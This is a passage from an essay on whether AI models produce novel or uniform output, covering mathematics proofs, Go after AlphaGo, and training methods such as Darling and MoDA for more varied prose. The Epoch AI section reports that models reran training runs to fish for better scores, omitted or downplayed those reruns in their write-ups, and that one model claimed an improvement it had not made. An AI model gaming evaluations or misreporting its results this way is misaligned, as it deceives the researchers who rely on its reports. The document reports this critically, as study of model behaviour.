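The results also do not show how often a model will find something unexpected. OpenAI found its proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and one success gives little information about the success rate. But the results do show that models can sometimes go beyond the typical view in their training text.

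### A test of inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test with a much less impressive result. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the models' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

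On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, and when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model reported an improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

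The copying fits the view that models fall back on familiar methods when a task calls for a new one. But newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training also failed to match its results, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

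The standard was also high, because SDPO is a published success and researchers rarely publish ideas that fail. Epoch AI compared the models with that paper rather than with people who had the same task and budget, so the test does not show how an ordinary research team would have done.

### Quick checks and cheap attempts

A conjecture is a fixed question, and a proposed answer is either right or wrong. By contrast, Epoch AI's models had to decide what to try, and could judge an idea only through expensive training runs whose results depended partly on luck.

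Unreliable checks are a serious problem when good ideas are rare. If one idea in 1,000 works, a check that passes it and 5% of the useless ideas will pass about 50 useless ones, so an idea that passes has only about a 2% chance of being the good one. Rerunning the check makes this worse, because each useless idea gets more chances to pass.

Attempting a mathematical problem also takes little effort now. *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that a single prompt can solve some difficult research problems, including some that Goldberg had tried and failed to solve. The prompt names the problem and tells the model to keep trying and check its results. Someone can send it for a hundred problems and publish only the successes. Epoch AI published the failures of the models it tested, so comparing its test with a list of famous solutions may make the gap between mathematics and AI research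 look larger than it is.

The kind of answer may matter too. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed in August that nearly all of the most famous problems models had solved were solved by finding counterexamples. Gowers added that models could also prove difficult statements, and expected their abilities to keep changing quickly. Few experts will spend years trying to disprove a conjecture that most of them believe, so there may be counterexamples left for a more patient searcher to find. Jacob Tsimerman, who also co-wrote the companion paper, told Scientific American that AIs "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

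Being able to check results quickly can help a model beat people without leading it to an unfamiliar method. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that improved a piece of code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, by more than 15% over the best human versions. The experts who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". By contrast, people invented Muon, a new training technique that cut the time needed in a public model-training contest by 21%.

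### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go has a fixed goal and a clear result, and a program can quickly play many games against itself. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, first learned to imitate human players and then improved through self-play, with wins and losses as its reward. In March 2016 it beat the former world champion Lee Sedol with moves that many professionals found strange, so learning from human games had not limited it to typical human play.

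*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 to find the point at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the records. After AlphaGo, this point came sharply earlier, even though the growing record of past games should push it later each year.

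Players' moves also improved, as judged by KataGo, a newer program that plays better than any human. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, it scored only 0.09 points lower.

New moves came earlier even when Shin and colleagues counted only those that differed from KataGo's choice, so players were not simply memorising a program's moves. This is good evidence that people explored more, although the timing alone cannot prove that AlphaGo was the cause.

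But games can be new compared with the past without being varied. If every professional adopted the same new opening, their games would differ from those of the 1990s but closely resemble one another. The novelty measure would detect some of this copying, because a sequence stops being new once someone has played it. It would miss players who all used the same few ideas in a slightly different order.

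*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) comes closer to testing for convergence. It compares the moves that 357 Korean professionals played between 2014 and 2020 with an AI program's choices. But a smaller gap would mean that people were playing better, not necessarily more alike, because two equally good moves can be quite different. Neither study counted the different openings that professionals used each year, which would be a direct test.

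### The Fields medallists' declaration

Mathematicians don't agree on what counts as progress the way Go players agree on what counts as winning. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, argue that AI companies are harming the subject by using its problems as a benchmark. They published the declaration on September 11, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, Howlett describes that problem as one of the hardest open questions in mathematics.

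The medallists accept that language models can solve major problems, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and teaching. If solutions arrive faster than people can absorb them, the number of answers may grow while understanding does not. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding also matters for a practical reason, because people who lack it cannot work out what they need to ask.

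The unit distance and Jacobian results show that mathematicians can quickly come to understand a model's discovery. Sawin simplified the unit distance proof by using a single prime number where the model had used several, and Tao had written an explanation of the Jacobian result by the day after it was announced. But both problems were famous and attracted expert attention, which results on less well-known problems may not get.

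In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but objects to treating understanding as everyone's main goal. Mathematicians differ in whether they seek understanding to solve problems or solve problems to gain understanding. Gowers thinks this variety has been good for the subject and does not want to tell those whose main goal is solving problems that their attitude is wrong.

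Proofs and Prompts published two further replies in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, shares the medallists' view of understanding but points out that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers. Doğan finds it strange to then blame machines for becoming "extraordinarily efficient" at producing them.

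### Do checkable rewards favour checkable problems?

The declaration is mainly about understanding, but it also suggests how research could become narrower. An automatic check can reward a proof of a precisely stated conjecture, but a check that rewards a useful definition, a good new question or a theory that makes old results easier to teach is much harder to write. RLVR should therefore help models most with questions that someone has already made precise, which gives mathematicians who use these models a reason to choose such questions. In the natural sciences, research that uses AI already concentrates on topics with plentiful data.

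Publicity may strengthen this pull. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, reports a worry among mathematicians that companies' announcements misrepresent the subject's priorities. A company would find it much easier to advertise the solution of a famous problem than a better definition.

Models could also narrow the range of methods that people learn. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student at Brown University, told Jeong Jong-o (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24 that students who get one quick answer from a model miss the chance to see a problem from several angles. Kwon also fears that researchers will follow only the directions that models suggest.

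This is an argument about incentives, and so far there is little direct evidence for it. The declaration contains no figures on which problems mathematicians now choose, and famous conjectures attracted them long before AI. The papers that followed the unit distance result suggest the opposite effect, since an AI proof drew attention to a little-explored connection between two fields. A fairer test would compare mathematicians who start using AI with similar ones who do not, measuring how much of each group's later work settles existing conjectures and how much introduces new questions.

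## Attempts to train blandness out of prose

A verifier can reward a correct proof or a working program, but no software can check whether an essay is worth reading. Software can check a text's length or count its clichés. To reward other qualities, developers applying reinforcement learning to prose need a substitute for the verifier. The usual one is a reward model, as in preference training. Another is a language model that grades texts against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "Avoids Cliche". Some developers add a measure of how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ.

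People who complain about bland prose may want a model's answers to differ more from one another, its writing to differ more from everyone else's, or its writing to be better. A writer can achieve one of these without the others. For example, a novelist with a strong voice writes books that are similar to each other but unlike other people's.

### Mannered prose

Reward models and graders normally score one text at a time, so their scores don't account for repetition across texts. An image that impresses a reader in one story may be tiresome by the tenth story that uses it.

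The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, listed the stylistic tics that two unrelated models shared, DeepSeek's R1 and an unreleased OpenAI model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the OpenAI model "really good" at creative writing, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*.

Scott Alexander summarises the analysis in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, on Astral Codex Ten. The stories are full of "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that grab attention. In one, a jar of laughter breaks and the sound collects on the floorboards. In another, emotions are "dyed and draped over sentences". Many of these phrases join something abstract to something concrete, and they keep returning to shadows, echoes, whispers and rivers. Nostalgebraist and another writer, Coagulopath, catalogued these habits. According to one entry, anyone who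 has read about ten R1 samples can recognise its style on sight.

The stories are close to one another but far from average human prose. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in conversations with newer models. Compared with paraphrases, frontier models overuse rare word sequences, nouns turned into verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses that leave out "that". These constructions are harder to read. The differences were smaller in essays and varied between models.

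The plots of models' stories may be more typical than their sentences. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with human stories from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones, and frontier models converged on what Hatzel calls a "mean" generic narrative. Their stories resembled individual human stories but lacked the variety of the human collection as a whole.

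Even so, some of the content that models repeat is unusual. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno sampled 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". These words are uncommon in published literature and in the text used for the first stage of training, but they occur in preference data that all current models have probably used. A story can therefore have a generic plot and still include details, such as a clockmaker, that few human authors would have chosen.

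Alexander thinks R1 and the OpenAI model write this way because they had little capacity and were under strong pressure to impress untrained raters, so they learned a few simple tricks that sound literary for half a second. The claim about raters is plausible, although Alexander is guessing about how the companies trained the models. The claim about capacity is more doubtful. R1 had 671 billion parameters, which was large for an open model in early 2025, and much stronger models still write in a mannered way.

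### Training for the average user

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models, blames the market as well as the training method. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Lambert argues that companies optimise their models for "the average user", which suppresses quirks because people disagree about what good writing is.

Suppose half of all users give a wry style 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 3. A lyrical style gets the opposite scores, and a plain style gets 7 from everyone. The wry and lyrical styles both average 6, so training on the average score favours the plain style, even though every user prefers one of the other two.

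Averaging raters' scores removes only the quirks that divide people. If most raters like a striking metaphor when they read it once, it gets a high average score, so averaging can preserve quirks like R1's flashy images.

Lambert gives several other reasons. Style competes with helpfulness, clarity and honesty during preference training, and is harder to measure. Good prose takes longer to read, but companies often pay the people who rate or write training examples by the item. Developers also train models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects, though the best writing often expresses a clear opinion. Fixing any of this would earn developers little money. Lambert says that GPT-4.5 wrote slightly better prose than its predecessors, but that OpenAI withdrew it soon after launch because it was slow and uneconomic.

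Lambert thinks base models show what is possible, because they have not had the training that narrows style, but are too unreliable to be good writers. The remedy would be a new training process designed for writing from the start.

The essayist Gwern is more hopeful about existing models. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, an overview of experiments up to mid-2025, describes having a model generate many ideas, rank them and develop the best. It also describes having a model write a style manual from a person's essays, and having it suggest edits to a passage, which the writer then uses as examples of what to avoid. Gwern found that this kind of search and personalisation could turn mediocre output into good work.

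A style manual drawn from one person's essays directly addresses the differences between writers by pulling each user's text towards that user's own style, much like the personal models in the mathematical study of writers and conformity. But someone has to supply the essays and judge the results, and few people who want a quick email will do that. Gwern's success therefore doesn't contradict Lambert's claim about what the ordinary product gives an ordinary user.

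Alexander asks why the taste of expert readers should count for more. On this view, bad taste means overusing tricks that nearly everyone likes at first, and experts dislike them because they have seen them too often. Children get great joy from sparkles and simple songs. If most users enjoy a model's metaphors, a company that trains for the average user is giving people what they want. The argument is weaker for text that millions of people read every day, because anyone who reads enough of it will also see the same tricks too often.

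### Less predictable, but better?

Lambert expected someone would eventually build a model just for writing. By August 2026 a new laboratory had done so, on the theory that the sameness of AI prose is a training problem. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) concluded in its subtitle that the approach had made the writing "less predictable—but not necessarily any better".

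This is one reviewer's opinion, but it is a reasonable warning about using unpredictability as a goal. The reviewer complained about particular habits in ordinary AI prose, such as groups of three, "not X, but Y", and a short closing sentence on why everything matters. A model could avoid all of these habits and still produce prose without substance.

A small experiment by a single developer shows how that can happen. For *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, Kannike (2026) wrote a program that counts these tics and scores each text per 1,000 words. Human writing usually scores under 15. Kannike then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 161 answers. On 40 new prompts, its average score fell from 121 to 12.5, and its em dashes fell from 20.5 per 1,000 words to none. The model still answered all 30 factual test questions correctly.

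A version that Kannike rejected gave the most useful result. It scored even better, at 9.9, but it wrote opinion pieces without opinions, invented studies and joined sentence after sentence with ", which", a habit that was not on the program's list. The final version needed a second filter to check whether each answer did what the prompt asked. Kannike describes the final version's voice as plain to the point of being flat.

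The program was a kind of verifier for prose, but it could check only for known faults. Training with it moved the model's style closer to human writing by one measure. Because the program scored each answer separately, though, the result does not show whether the model's answers differ more from one another.

Banning a habit everywhere may also be a mistake. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, describes a preprint about epanorthosis, the figure of speech in which a writer makes a statement and immediately corrects it. The preprint reports early signs that models overuse it in some genres and underuse it in others, so making a model sound human would require adjusting the habit by genre.

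### Multiplying quality by difference

Another approach compares a model's answers with one another during training instead of using a list of faults. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called Darling.

The model writes several answers to one prompt. A classifier, which learned from human judgements, then decides for each pair whether the two answers mean the same. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. In the researchers' example, a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three, so its diversity is 2/3. The other two jokes score 1. The reward is

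reward = quality × diversity

Suppose a reward model gives the two "bug" jokes 0.9 each for quality and the others 0.7 and 0.5. Training reinforces answers that score above the group's average.

| Joke | Quality | Above or below average | Quality × diversity | Above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bug" joke 1 | 0.9 | +0.15 | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Bug" joke 2 | 0.9 | +0.15 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Third joke | 0.7 | −0.05 | 0.7 | +0.10 |
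| Fourth joke | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.10 |

If training rewarded only quality, it would push the model towards "bug" jokes and away from the other two. Darling reinforces the good joke that appeared only once and still discourages the weak one. Li and colleagues multiply the two scores because they have different scales, and one could outweigh the other in a sum.

Two Llama models were trained on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, with eight answers to each. The table gives the average number of different answers on the NoveltyBench variety test and a chess-style rating for creative writing, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.

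| Training | Different answers (8B) | Writing rating (8B) | Different answers (70B) | Writing rating (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.28 | 636 | 2.95 | 737 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 659 | 2.31 | 1261 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely answers | 3.53 | 724 | 3.15 | 1346 |
| Darling | 5.49 | 905 | 4.26 | 1531 |

Training the smaller model for quality alone, with ordinary GRPO, removed about 60% of its different answers. Training it with Darling preserved them and raised its writing rating much more. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8% under ordinary GRPO, so that measure would have missed most of the loss. The model's content became less varied while its wording stayed varied, as happened in the Olmo models' stories.

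These are the best results of any method here, but language models judged the quality. The classifier used to train Darling also learned from the same human judgements as the one NoveltyBench uses to count different answers, so Darling's variety score comes from a test very similar to the one it trained on.

One of the paper's own examples shows a possible weakness in its scores. A user asks for one website to try first for a leather wallet, without the whole thought process. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The Darling version suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, which is more varied and arguably more helpful. But each suggestion came with a long list of reasons, which the user had more or less asked it to leave out. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their reasons differ, even though the advice is the same,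 and longer answers leave more room for such differences.

In mathematics, a verifier supplies the quality score. Li and colleagues trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters on 10,000 problems and tested them on four recent competitions. Darling did better than GRPO both on the first attempt and over many attempts. They attribute this to the reward for different solutions, which makes a model explore more during training and so find better ones. Re:Max, which replays correct solutions the model has already found, also raised both accuracy and variety.

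### Numbered roles

Darling changes a model's behaviour on every request, including those where people want only the best answer. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method called MoDA that makes variety optional. During training, the model's instructions begin with a line such as "You are role 3". The model answers each prompt in six roles, and each role earns a bonus for differing from the others. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to learn how they should differ. After training, a user who wants variety can send the same prompt to several roles. If the instructions give no role number, the model should behave as usual.

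In simplified form, the reward for each answer is

reward = quality + gate × distance to the nearest other answer − penalties

The distance comes from embeddings. Only the distance to the nearest answer counts, so two identical jokes get almost no bonus, however different the other answers are. In Darling, each would still have a diversity of 2/3.

The gate is 1 if the answer is good enough and 0 if it is not, so nonsense earns no bonus for being unusual. To set the standard for a prompt, the researchers take five answers from the original model and score them with a reward model:

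threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 4 and 7 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, so an answer scoring slightly below the old average of 4 would still qualify. The penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and mentioning the role number, all of which could make answers look different without making them more useful.

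Training Qwen3-8B this way raised embedding variety by 155.5% on four sets of open-ended tasks in science and creative writing. It also raised the average score on seven general tests, including school maths and factual questions, by 10.3 percentage points. The effective number of different answers was 4.4 with MoDA and 2.9 with DivPO, the strongest earlier method the researchers tested. When they asked for a shade of blue 100 times, MoDA gave 40 different shades. The published percentages imply that the original model gave 18.

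Much of this improvement is in embedding distance, which MoDA rewards directly but which is a weak guide to differences in meaning. The shades of blue are easier to interpret because anyone can count them.

MoDA varies the answers available to one user but does not necessarily make that user's work different from other people's. Two people who use role 1 to generate a story may get much the same one, and so may two people who leave out the role number.

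### Asking for several answers at once

Users can also get more variety without new training. In verbalized sampling, a person asks for several answers, such as five jokes, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed it as a way around raters' preference for familiar text. A request for several jokes brings out a typical range instead of the single most typical joke that a request for one would, and models are much better at describing a range of answers than at drawing from it. In their tests on creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request.

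The method works with any chatbot, but five stories take about five times as much computation as one. The model also writes down the probabilities itself, and they may not match the ones it uses to choose words.

The benefit to a group of users may be smaller than the benefit to each user. If a thousand people get the same list of five jokes and each picks one at random with equal chances, the effective number of jokes rises from 1 to 5, and it stays at 5 however many more people ask. If everyone takes the first joke, it stays at 1.

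Other prompting methods have had mixed results. Asking for lists from several personas made GPT-4o's plots more varied, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept repeating research ideas even when the prompt included earlier titles. Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or raising the temperature, did not make their stories meaningfully less alike. In the test with shades of blue, a method that uses random strings to introduce chance produced 16 shades, two fewer than asking the original model directly.

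*Forty Shades of Blue* describes such methods as a partial remedy and argues for changing the training instead. Asking for a list still takes little effort for someone who can't retrain a model. The reader then has to choose the best item, because the method doesn't improve the writing by itself.

### When sameness is useful

More variety is harmful when a question has one right answer. Suppose a model answers a factual question eight times. Seven answers are correct and score 0.9 for quality, while the eighth is wrong but fluent and scores 0.2. Each correct answer differs from only one of the other seven, so Darling's formula gives it 0.9 × 1/7, or about 0.13. The wrong answer differs from all seven and keeps its full 0.2, so training would reinforce the mistake. This can't happen in Li and colleagues' maths tests, where a wrong answer has a quality of 0. MoDA's gate would prevent it only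 if the wrong answer scored below the threshold.

The kind of variety people want also depends on the task. Someone solving an equation wants the same result every time but may benefit from seeing different methods. A hospital wants every leaflet about a drug to give the same dose, though it may need different wording for children and adults. Someone who asks for ten story ideas wants different plots, not ten paraphrases of one plot. A single diversity score for all these tasks would reward the wrong kind of variety in some of them.

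Readers also often need plain, uniform prose. Lambert concedes that literary writing would be worse for most of what he uses AI for, and that nobody will ever read most of the text agents produce.

Wedding speeches are a harder case because each person needs only one good speech and has no reason to turn on a model's diverse mode. If thousands of people accept the default, guests who go to several weddings will hear the same jokes. Li and colleagues' approach could help because it changes the default, so people who each ask once would get different speeches.
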